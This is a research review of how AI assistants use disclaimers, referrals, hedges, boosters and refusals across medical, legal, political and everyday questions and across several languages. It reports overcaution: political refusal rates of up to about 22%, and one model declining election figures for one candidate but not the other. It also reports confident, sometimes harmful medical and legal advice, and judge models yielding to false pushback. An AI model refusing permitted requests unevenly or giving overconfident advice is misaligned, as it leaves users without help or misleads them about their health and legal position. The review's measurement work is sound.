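*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested 17 language models on 500 medical questions. The questions came from common web searches about symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. A suggestion to consult a doctor did not count.

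| Year of model | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. The researchers ran every model in early 2025, so the figure describes the version OpenAI offered then, which may differ from what people used in 2022. Without GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate still falls from 12.4% to 0.97%.

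The 2024 average also depends mostly on one model. Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. If the average weights all nine models equally, the other eight included one in about 1% of answers on average, so most models had nearly stopped using disclaimers by then.

GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake can be just as dangerous.

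Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for answers about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The other three models from 2025 included almost none, so the average across all four is about 10%. The rate for images therefore seems to have halved, while the rate for written questions fell almost to zero.

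Chatbots also gave confident medical answers in a test from early 2025, published in BMJ Open and summarized in BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026). Researchers asked five chatbots a total of 250 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The chatbots gave few caveats or disclaimers and refused to answer only twice. The researchers rated half of the answers problematic, meaning that an answer could plausibly lead someone to ineffective treatment or harm.

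The summary gives no rate for those caveats, so nobody can compare them with the figures from Sharma and colleagues. The researchers also wrote the questions to push chatbots toward misinformation, which probably raised the share of problematic answers.

### Referrals in mental-health answers

Assistants that rarely add disclaimers may still refer people to a professional. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models on 19 cases, including depression, panic disorder and recent bereavement. They wrote each case three ways, as a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one and a person describing themselves. They asked the models for either general recommendations or a particular kind of treatment, such as medication, and collected 35,055 answers.

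| Who is asking | Answers that advise seeing a professional | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 66% | 6% |
| Caregiver or patient | 95% | 14% |
| All | 85% | 11% |

Sharma and colleagues didn't count referrals, so their 0.97% should be compared with the 11% with a disclaimer rather than the 85%. The 11% is still much higher. The subject may be one reason, because mental health was also where GPT-3.5 Turbo used the most disclaimers. The prompts also differed, and a user who describes months of depression and asks for a recommendation seems more likely to receive a disclaimer than someone who types a short search query.

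The choice of models matters even more. Twenty-one of the 41 models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%. A later model from the same family, Qwen 3.8 Max, included one in at most 4% of answers for every kind of asker. xAI's models seem to have become more likely to include disclaimers for a time. Grok 3 gave none in the 2025 study, but Grok 4.3 gave one in more than half of its answers to patients and caregivers. The questions were different, so this may not be a real change, but it's a reason not to assume disclaimers have disappeared for good.

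The referral rate is less certain than it looks. Flathers and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to label the answers. On a test sample, it marked 85% of answers as containing a referral, while human coders marked 74%. The human coders also often disagreed with each other about referrals (chance-corrected agreement of 0.39), but agreed much more on disclaimers (0.79).

The gap between clinicians and other users could also be partly due to whether the diagnosis was named. The clinician's version named it in all 17 cases that involved a condition, the patient's in seven and the caregiver's in six. Someone who has only described symptoms has more reason to see a professional than someone whose diagnosis is settled.

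The models also worded treatments differently depending on the audience. They gave a dose in 80 of 211 mentions of two antipsychotics for obsessive-compulsive disorder when answering clinicians, but in only 4 of 82 when answering patients and caregivers. A patient was more likely to read that "sometimes doctors add a low-dose antipsychotic".

Some of the caution was useful because it described a specific risk, unlike a disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor". Of 541 answers about generalized anxiety that mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, 539 warned of dependence, set a time limit or explained that it wasn't a first choice.

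### Legal advice and missing facts

Legal answers show a similar mixture of direct advice and referrals. In most US states, only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to another person's situation, although anyone may explain it in general terms. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) turned 65 court cases about unlicensed legal help into requests that ordinary people might make. They gave these requests to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026 and used another language model to classify the 26,910 answers.

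By this count, 58.4% of answers gave legal advice and 81.0% referred the user to a lawyer or legal aid group, so at least 39% did both. Only 61.5% made a strong referral, such as "you should contact an attorney", rather than suggesting that the user consider one.

Escher and colleagues conclude that newer models give more legal advice and fewer referrals. The evidence for the rise in advice is strong (p = 0.0038), but the fall in referrals could be due to chance (p = 0.077). Referrals declined more clearly within conversations, where 22 of the 23 models made them less often after the first answer, typically by about 13 percentage points. This may be reasonable, since a user who has just read "talk to a lawyer" doesn't necessarily need to read it again.

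Developers' rules may also affect how much advice a model gives. Anthropic's 2023 constitution included a rule against giving the impression of specific legal advice, which the 2026 version dropped. Claude Fable 5, released after the change, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released before it. But Haiku was Anthropic's default model for free users and Fable was its top paid model, so the difference may also reflect ability.

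In one of the paper's examples, a user had shouted "I resign" during an argument and asked whether it counted. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer began "I am not a lawyer" and then gave general information. GPT-5.5 Pro stated that it was assuming the user lived in California, then wrote that the employer "may very likely" treat this as a resignation. The newer answer replaces the disclaimer with a hedge and gives the user more information about what the conclusion depends on.

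Models often fail to point out such dependencies, according to a study of Chinese civil law. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 students read real cases and then write requests for advice from memory. Students without legal training included 68.1% of the facts that decided the case, compared with 86.6% for law students. The researchers gave the incomplete requests to three models and had a fourth classify the answers.

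| What the answer did | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated that information was missing | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Discussed how the missing facts could change the outcome | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
| Gave general advice without discussing them | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
| Predicted the verdict | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

In one case, a woman took 500 bundles of cornstalks from a farmer's field days after the two signed a document to settle an earlier dispute. Although the document might have given her the cornstalks, Kimi K2.5 told the farmer "you can absolutely sue her for the 4,500 RMB loss".

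The paper emphasizes how rarely the models said that information was missing. But an answer that works through the possible scenarios also warns the user that facts are missing. If we count those answers, the models addressed the missing facts roughly a third to two-fifths of the time. The students had asked whether their claims would succeed, which invites a prediction.

Even when prompted to ask for missing facts, models don't reliably tell complete requests from incomplete ones. Claude Opus 5 was the best of the ten models at this, but its F1 score was only 0.72.

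There is little direct evidence on hedging in legal answers. Neither study counted hedges on individual legal claims, so "you will win" and "you will probably win" would both count as advice or a prediction.

### Caveats about where a rule applies

Answers about public policy can need a caveat even when nothing is uncertain. For example, most adults in England pay for prescriptions, but people in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland don't. "Prescriptions cost money in the UK" is therefore misleading, and the way to fix it is to say "in England" rather than to add "I think".

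Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 benchmark by a British fact-checking charity, found this kind of error in several chatbots. The charity asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on topics ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Several models gave a single rule for the whole UK even though its four nations have different rules. Some also presented outdated information as current. The models did better on misinformation, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions.

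### Political and moral questions

The BMJ Open study checked whether chatbots gave false balance to unscientific claims. Answers to political questions are often meant to present several sides, so doing so doesn't necessarily show that a model is unsure of any fact.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports how often models add hedges or counterarguments when a user asks for only one side of a political argument. It also scores models on even-handedness, meaning whether they treat matching requests from opposite political sides the same way.

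| Model | Added hedges or opposing views | Refused | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37% | 1% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 8% | 91% |
| Grok 4.3 | 30% | 10% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27% | 7% | 82% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro added opposing views least often, but it was far more even-handed than Grok 4.3. The paper treats adding opposing views as a matter of style, largely unrelated to political consistency. The measure combines hedges with counterarguments, so it can't show how often a model weakened a claim.

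Refusals vary more with the topic. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of writing help on issues in Sweden's 2026 election, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Mistral's model to 2.9% for DeepSeek's. On international conflicts, *Poli-Bias* (2026) found that Mistral Small 3.2 never fully refused, while a large Qwen 3.5 model did so in 22.2% of its answers. Models from one developer can differ almost as much, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 21.1% of the time and the smaller gpt-oss-20b 0.7%.

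How researchers count balanced answers can change a model's apparent politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) treats both-sides answers as refusals and leaves them out of the main analysis, then repeats the analysis with each one scored 5, the midpoint. Suppose a model scores 8 on four answers and presents both sides in the other six. Its average looks strongly partisan (8) without the balanced answers and fairly moderate (6.2) with them.

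Scoring political hedging with a language model adds further uncertainty. In August 2026, *Jagged Judges* tested nine models as judges, and one task was to rate political answers from 1 (most direct) to 5 (most hedged). When researchers falsely told a judge that three independent reviewers disagreed with its rating, it moved the score by at least two points in about 32% of cases. When judges only had to choose between "hedged" and "direct", they changed their verdict 54% of the time.

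These results come from answers chosen because judges were likely to be unsure about them. Across all the study's tasks, repeating or slightly changing the request altered only 2% to 9% of verdicts. Ordinary scoring, in which nobody argues with the judge, should therefore be much more stable. But the hedging ratings have no agreed correct answers, so a stable score could still be wrong.

Direct evidence on moral questions is scarcer. *Jagged Judges* cites a 2025 study by Radharapu and colleagues in which models tended to take strong positions on questions without a consensus. It also cites a 2023 study by Scherrer and colleagues in which models' answers to ambiguous moral questions depended more on the wording. A model could therefore sound sure of a moral judgment that it would change if the user rephrased the question.

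Sadi and colleagues also gave their five open models 100 opinion questions. Raters judged 67.8% of the answers to clearly worded questions to be balanced. The rate fell to 27.0% when the questions left out a key detail. Some of that drop may come from requests for clarification, which don't present any side.

### Everyday questions

The quiz tests showed that models rarely express doubt about trivia unless asked to. Everyday safety questions produce far more caution, in the form of warnings rather than expressions of doubt. Sadi and colleagues asked five models 50 such questions, including why you should never mix bleach and ammonia, and 90.8% of the answers contained a safety caveat. The same models hedged only about one in six of their answers to factual questions.

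A safety caveat warns of danger and doesn't have to express doubt. The high rate is also unsurprising when the question is about a danger. More revealingly, the rate rose to 99.2% when users introduced themselves as patients who had "just" received a prescription, even though some of the questions concerned ladders or grease fires. Claiming to be a physician or a researcher didn't clearly change the rate.

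Ordinary personal advice falls between trivia and medicine, and there is little evidence on how often assistants qualify it. *WildSEEK* (2026) offers a sensible way to score it. Its rules require a disclaimer or a referral in personal advice to someone struggling with debt or gambling, but not in an answer to "What is a mortgage?" They also penalize unnecessary disclaimers, so a model can't get full marks by adding the same notice to everything.

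### Uncertainty or liability?

If caution follows real uncertainty, assistants should be most careful when the answer is least certain. If it follows liability or sensitivity, they should be most careful when a mistake could injure someone, cause offense or lead to a lawsuit. Many medical and legal questions are both uncertain and risky, so a good test would need questions that separate the two:

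| | Answer is well established | Answer is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Little at stake | "How many legs does a spider have?" | "Which is the oldest pub in England?" |
| A lot at stake | "Can I mix bleach and ammonia?" | "Will this antidepressant work for me?" |

If liability drives hedging, caution should appear in the bottom row, and if uncertainty drives it, caution should appear in the right-hand column. Disclaimers and referrals seem to fit the liability pattern better. One example from the mental-health audit is lisdexamfetamine, the only drug US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked for general recommendations, models suggested it in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients. Twenty models never suggested it to patients in that situation, yet when asked to rate treatments from −3 to +3, they gave it +2.2 for patients and +2.0 for clinicians.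 Doubt about the drug can't explain why they left it out. However, patients need a prescription for it, so sending them to a doctor first is reasonable.

In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), a study of predictions about the 2024 US election, Claude 3 Haiku declined to give figures for Kamala Harris, citing the risk of influencing politics, but gave them for Donald Trump. The model had no obvious reason to be more uncertain about one candidate than the other.

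Hedging may also vary with emotional tone. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models explain probabilities less often when a scenario is severe or the user sounds anxious. If that holds for newer models, some users get less information about uncertainty when they most need it.

In other results, hedging matches real uncertainty better. In the legal audit, 21 of 23 models gave more legal advice when users mentioned which state they lived in. Escher and colleagues interpret this as the models being more willing to advise people who share personal details. But laws differ between states, so knowing the user's state also removes a good reason for caution. In the study of medical images, more accurate models used fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). However, newer models tend to be more accurate and to use fewer disclaimers, so one change may not have caused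 the other.

Hedging in human writing also reflects both uncertainty about the subject and concern about risk. Thelwall found the strongest claims in the formal sciences and the weakest in the humanities and social sciences, which seems to match how certain the results can be. But a model rated the papers, and its ratings may have depended partly on their topics. In medicine, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians who rewrote parts of AI-drafted notes added hedges more often than they removed them. In earlier interviews, clinicians described hedging as a routine way to manage risk. An assistant that learned from such notes could pick up hedges meant to protect against lawsuits as well as hedges that express doubt about a diagnosis.

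The evidence is less clear for hedges on claims. Hedged answers are usually wrong more often than unhedged ones, so hedges seem to follow uncertainty to some extent. But they didn't in Radau's test on magnetic resonance imaging, even though accuracy varied widely by topic. In Sadi and colleagues' study, models got 57.4% of specialist questions wrong, compared with 34.0% of general ones. Sadi and colleagues have released all their labels, so researchers could check whether the specialist questions also received more hedges.

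## How models mark certainty in different languages

Most results so far come from English, whose hedges rarely have exact counterparts in other languages. Speakers of different languages also soften or strengthen their claims at different rates, and some languages mark the source of a claim in their grammar. An assistant that hedged equally often in every language could sound timid in one and blunt in another.

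### Different norms

Rathi and colleagues summarize linguists' findings on human speakers. English and French speakers mostly use moderate expressions, such as "I'm pretty sure". Japanese speakers routinely use hedges, such as "I think" or "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers use more boosters.

Claims about how much speakers of a language hedge are rough generalizations. Thelwall cites a comparison of applied linguistics articles in which German authors hedged more than Chinese authors, although both languages are supposed to favor boosters. *An intercultural analysis of the use of hedging* compares the conclusions of articles that Chinese and Anglophone scholars wrote in English. The Anglophone scholars hedged more overall, but the difference was clear for only one type of hedge, "I" or "we" followed by a non-factive verb, as in "we believe". The Chinese scholars may have been just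 as cautious but less inclined to mention themselves. When a model adds hedges to essays by Chinese learners of English, it may simply be following Anglophone custom.

Norms also vary within a language. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) studied Japanese medical videos and separated formal hedges, such as *osoraku* ("probably"), from conversational ones, such as *kamo* ("might") and *ki ga suru* ("I feel that"). When a small Qwen model summarized the transcripts, conversational hedges became much rarer. Words that express certainty also became rarer, so the summaries didn't simply sound surer. The summaries still had about nine conversational and five formal hedges per 1,000 words, so a word list based on formal Japanese would miss most of the hedges in them.

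### Why a translated scale fails

An English scale of decisiveness would give wrong results if its phrases were translated and the scale applied to answers in other languages. Some of GPT-4o's phrases from the study by Rathi and colleagues show why. Crowdworkers who reported advanced proficiency in each language rated how certain the phrases sounded.

| Phrase | Literal meaning | Rated as |
|---|---|---|
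| "It is likely X" | – | Moderate |
| "Es ist wahrscheinlich X" (German) | It is likely X | Weak |
| "Je pense que c'est X" (French) | I think it's X | Moderate |
| "Ich denke, dass es X ist" (German) | I think it's X | Moderate |
| "X da to omou" (Japanese) | I think it's X | Weak |

The German rating for "likely" may reflect a real difference in meaning. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) cites a study in which German accountants assigned lower probabilities to the probability expressions in international accounting standards than American accountants did.

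The same problem affects tests of how models interpret such words. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4's estimates differed from human ones when the context was Chinese, but the human estimates came from Americans. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) points out that "probable" and "very likely" may have different meanings in English and Chinese, which alone could explain the gap.

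### Five languages compared

The most detailed study of wording across languages is still by Rathi and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, all from 2024. They used 7,494 multiple-choice questions from an English test of 57 subjects, with parallel versions in French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. For each language, ten crowdworkers suggested ways of sounding certain and uncertain. The researchers put the five most common suggestions of each kind into sample answers for the models to imitate. They ran every question with three different sets of samples.

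The table shows the results for GPT-4o. The shares of hedges and boosters are percentages of the answers that contained a marker, and a dash means the paper's text gives no figure.

| Language | Answers with a marker | Hedges | Boosters | All answers: wrong | Boosted answers: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29% | 4% | 42% | 19.0% | 11% |
| French | 89% | 9% | – | 23.7% | 16% |
| German | 55% | – | 53% | 22.2% | 15% |
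| Japanese | 77% | 59% | – | 22.9% | 15% |
| Mandarin | 23% | – | 80% | 24.3% | 18% |

GPT-4o's choices broadly match the human norms, with many hedges in Japanese and many boosters in German and Mandarin. The samples contained equal numbers of certain and uncertain phrases in every language, so the differences can't come from the mix of phrases in the samples.

GPT-4o's boosted answers were wrong more often in Mandarin than in English (18% against 11%), but it also made more mistakes in Mandarin overall. In English, the error rate for boosted answers was about 0.59 times the overall rate. If the same ratio had held in Mandarin, about 14% of boosted answers would have been wrong. By this estimate, lower ability accounts for a little under half of the gap. The rest may come from how often GPT-4o used boosters in Mandarin, since a phrase that appears in most answers can't distinguish the reliable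 ones. The estimate is rough because the overall error rates also include answers without a marker.

The number of answers that were both boosted and wrong depends on how often GPT-4o used boosters and how often it was wrong when it did. Out of 100 answers with a marker, about five were both boosted and wrong in English, eight in German and 14 in Mandarin.

The Llama models' boosted answers were wrong more often in some languages than in others almost entirely because the models were less accurate in those languages. Llama 3.1 70B got 66% of its boosted answers wrong in German and 36% in English, but its error rates across all answers were similar, at 66% and 33%. The gap is therefore not evidence that the model was much more overconfident in German. In the four languages for which the paper tabulates error rates, both Llama models' error rates with a booster were within three percentage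 points of their overall rates, so their boosters carried almost no information about whether an answer was right.

Several other problems affect the comparison:

- **Missing answers.** The researchers dropped answers without a marker, which removed 71% of GPT-4o's English answers and 77% of its Mandarin ones. The smaller Llama model produced a marker in only 1% of its Mandarin answers.
- **Dates.** They collected GPT-4o's Mandarin answers in February 2025 and the others in September 2024, so OpenAI may have changed the model in between.
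- **Ratings.** The Mandarin boosters among GPT-4o's most common phrases all use the word *bǎwò*, roughly "assurance". If raters had judged "I have great assurance" to be moderate, the 80% figure could have been much lower. Agreement between raters was also lowest in Mandarin.

The Japanese figure similarly depends on *to omou* ("I think"), which appears in four of the five most common Japanese hedges. In a separate experiment, bilingual participants gave Japanese hedges less weight than English ones, so they relied more often on answers hedged in Japanese.

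### Evidentials in the grammar

English speakers can leave out phrases that mark the source of a claim, such as "apparently" or "I heard", but some languages make this harder. Speakers of Cuzco Quechua can attach *-mi* to a claim they vouch for directly, *-si* to one they heard from somebody else and *-chá* to a guess. The World Atlas of Language Structures, a database that *Geospatial distributions reflect rates of evolution of features of language* (2018) draws on, divides languages into those without grammatical evidentials, those that mark only indirect evidence and those that mark both direct and indirect evidence.

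Turkish has two past-tense suffixes, written *-DI* and *-mIş*, with capitals for the sounds that change from word to word. *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü* means "Ahmet saw Ali" and traditionally implies that the speaker witnessed it. *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş* means that Ahmet apparently or reportedly saw Ali. Linguists disagree about whether *-DI* marks direct evidence or is an ordinary past tense that merely sounds more committed. Whether a researcher counts *-DI* as a booster therefore determines whether they find boosters throughout Turkish text or almost none.

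In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) tested whether the choice of suffix depends on how trustworthy a source is. They asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water..." and "According to the lady next door, the water...". They then gave ten open models a larger set of 200 sentences in three ways. The table shows how often people and some of the models chose *-DI*, leaving out answers with neither suffix.

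| Who completed the sentence | Trusted source | Doubtful source |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 68% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B, free completion | 98% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B, told to use the past tense | 98% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B, choosing between two forms | 79% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Turkish version), choosing between two forms | 60% | 44% |
| Orbita, free completion | 67% | 82% |

People used *-DI* more often when they trusted the source. Gemma 3 shifted in the same direction but hardly ever used *-mIş* in free completion. Orbita shifted in the opposite direction, and most other models showed no clear effect or gave too few usable answers. One model never produced either suffix in free completion.

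The native speakers mostly chose *-DI* after a trusted source, even though they hadn't witnessed the events and the traditional rule calls for *-mIş* in that case. An assistant hasn't witnessed any of the events it describes either, so a preference for *-DI* is not a mistake in itself, although Gemma 3's was far stronger than the speakers'.

Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that people and models differ clearly, partly because most models scored close to chance when choosing between the two forms. They counted an answer as correct if it used *-DI* for a trusted source and *-mIş* for a doubtful one. By that standard, the native speakers would have scored only 58%, because they often used either suffix with either source. The Turkish version of Gemma 2 also scored 58%, and its preference shifted by 16 percentage points, the same as the speakers' did. No model's shift in this task was statistically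 significant after correction for testing several models, but a test with only 200 sentences could easily have missed a real effect. The evidence for a gap is convincing for most of the models but weaker for the best ones.

The study didn't include any of the leading closed assistants. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a translation project for 1,600 languages, lists direct, reported and inferred evidentials among the grammatical features it used to build its text collection. Texts like these could help researchers test evidentials in many more languages.

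### Newer models giving advice

Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, offer some evidence on newer models. They translated 600 questions about problems with colleagues, friends, partners and family into 12 languages and had eight models answer them. The models then translated their answers into English, and a program counted the tentative words. The table gives the change from answers to the original English questions, in standard deviations.

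| Model | Question and answer in the other language | Question in the other language, answer in English |
|---|---|---|
| All eight models | −0.21 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.53 | −0.42 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.33 | −0.11 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | −0.41 | −0.05 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.07 | +0.10 |

On average, advice written in other languages contained fewer tentative words than English advice. The difference was largest for East Asian languages (−0.32) and smallest for Germanic ones (−0.11). Two Gemma models were exceptions, using slightly more tentative words in other languages than in English.

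Translating the answers into English may have removed some hedges. A translator could easily drop *to omou* from a Japanese sentence because it sounds unnecessary in English. The answers in the last column were written in English, so they avoid this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 shows most of its fall there too, so translating the answers can't be the main reason. For Qwen, nearly all of the fall appears only when the answer itself is in another language, so lost hedges could still explain it. Errors in translating the questions probably matter little, since the overall count barely changed (+0.01) when the questions were translated into another language and back before the models answered in English.

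The East Asian result seems to conflict with GPT-4o's frequent hedging in Japanese, but it combines Japanese with Korean and Chinese. The tasks also differ, because Rathi and colleagues gave the models phrases to imitate in each language and Won and Hu did not.

Telling a model to answer in English as a native speaker of another language didn't reproduce the pattern. Tentative words fell by 0.17 for East Asian personas and by 0.24 for Romance-language personas, which reverses the order of the two groups. Researchers therefore can't use such personas in place of testing a model in the language itself.

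### Do English habits carry over?

Rathi and colleagues found that hedges made up 59% of GPT-4o's epistemic markers in Japanese, compared with about 4% in English. Their results don't show models carrying English habits of certainty into other languages, a concern they raise because models learn from far more English than any other language.

The evidence for carry-over comes from features of language other than certainty markers. In *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026), Chinese and English speakers interpreted words like "this" and "that" differently, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered almost identically in both languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) cites earlier work in which models wrote unnatural sentences in languages other than English, as if with an accent.

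*A Universal Vibe?* (2026) reports features inside Gemma 2 9B that control how informal its text sounds. Adjusting them also worked in six languages that weren't used to find them. The features were most strongly associated with English words, and strong adjustments sometimes made the model switch to English. If hedging works similarly, training a model to sound firmer in English could also make it sound firmer in Turkish. Nobody has shown this for hedges, and informality is a different aspect of tone.

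Training seems to affect confidence scores across languages. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction training made models overconfident in languages with little available text, because their confidence rose without a matching improvement in accuracy. This happened even when the training data didn't include those languages. Stated confidence can also be lower for non-English text. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), models rated how difficult texts were to read, with an average confidence of 0.77 for non-English texts and 0.81 for English ones.

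A model's calibration may depend more on its knowledge of the subject than on the language it writes in. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to state their confidence as a percentage, in English and in Marathi, a language of western India. Translating English questions into Marathi changed calibration fairly little, but calibration was much worse on 201 questions that native speakers had written from local Marathi news. The five-language study used only questions translated from an English test, so it may understate how often an assistant is confidently wrong about the places where its users live.

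### Unmeasured languages and models

No published study seems to have counted how often the latest assistants hedge unprompted in languages other than English. The advice study comes closest, but it counted words only after translation. Faithfulness across languages is also unmeasured, so GPT-4o's Japanese hedges may have marked its least certain answers or simply followed Japanese custom. Researchers could find out by sampling repeated answers in each language and having native speakers rate the wording.

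The research gaps are larger for languages with less text online. The five-language study covers only widely used languages, the Marathi study measures percentages instead of wording, and the Turkish study leaves out the assistants most people use. For Quechua, there seems to be no test of whether an assistant repeating a rumor would choose *-si* or *-mi*.
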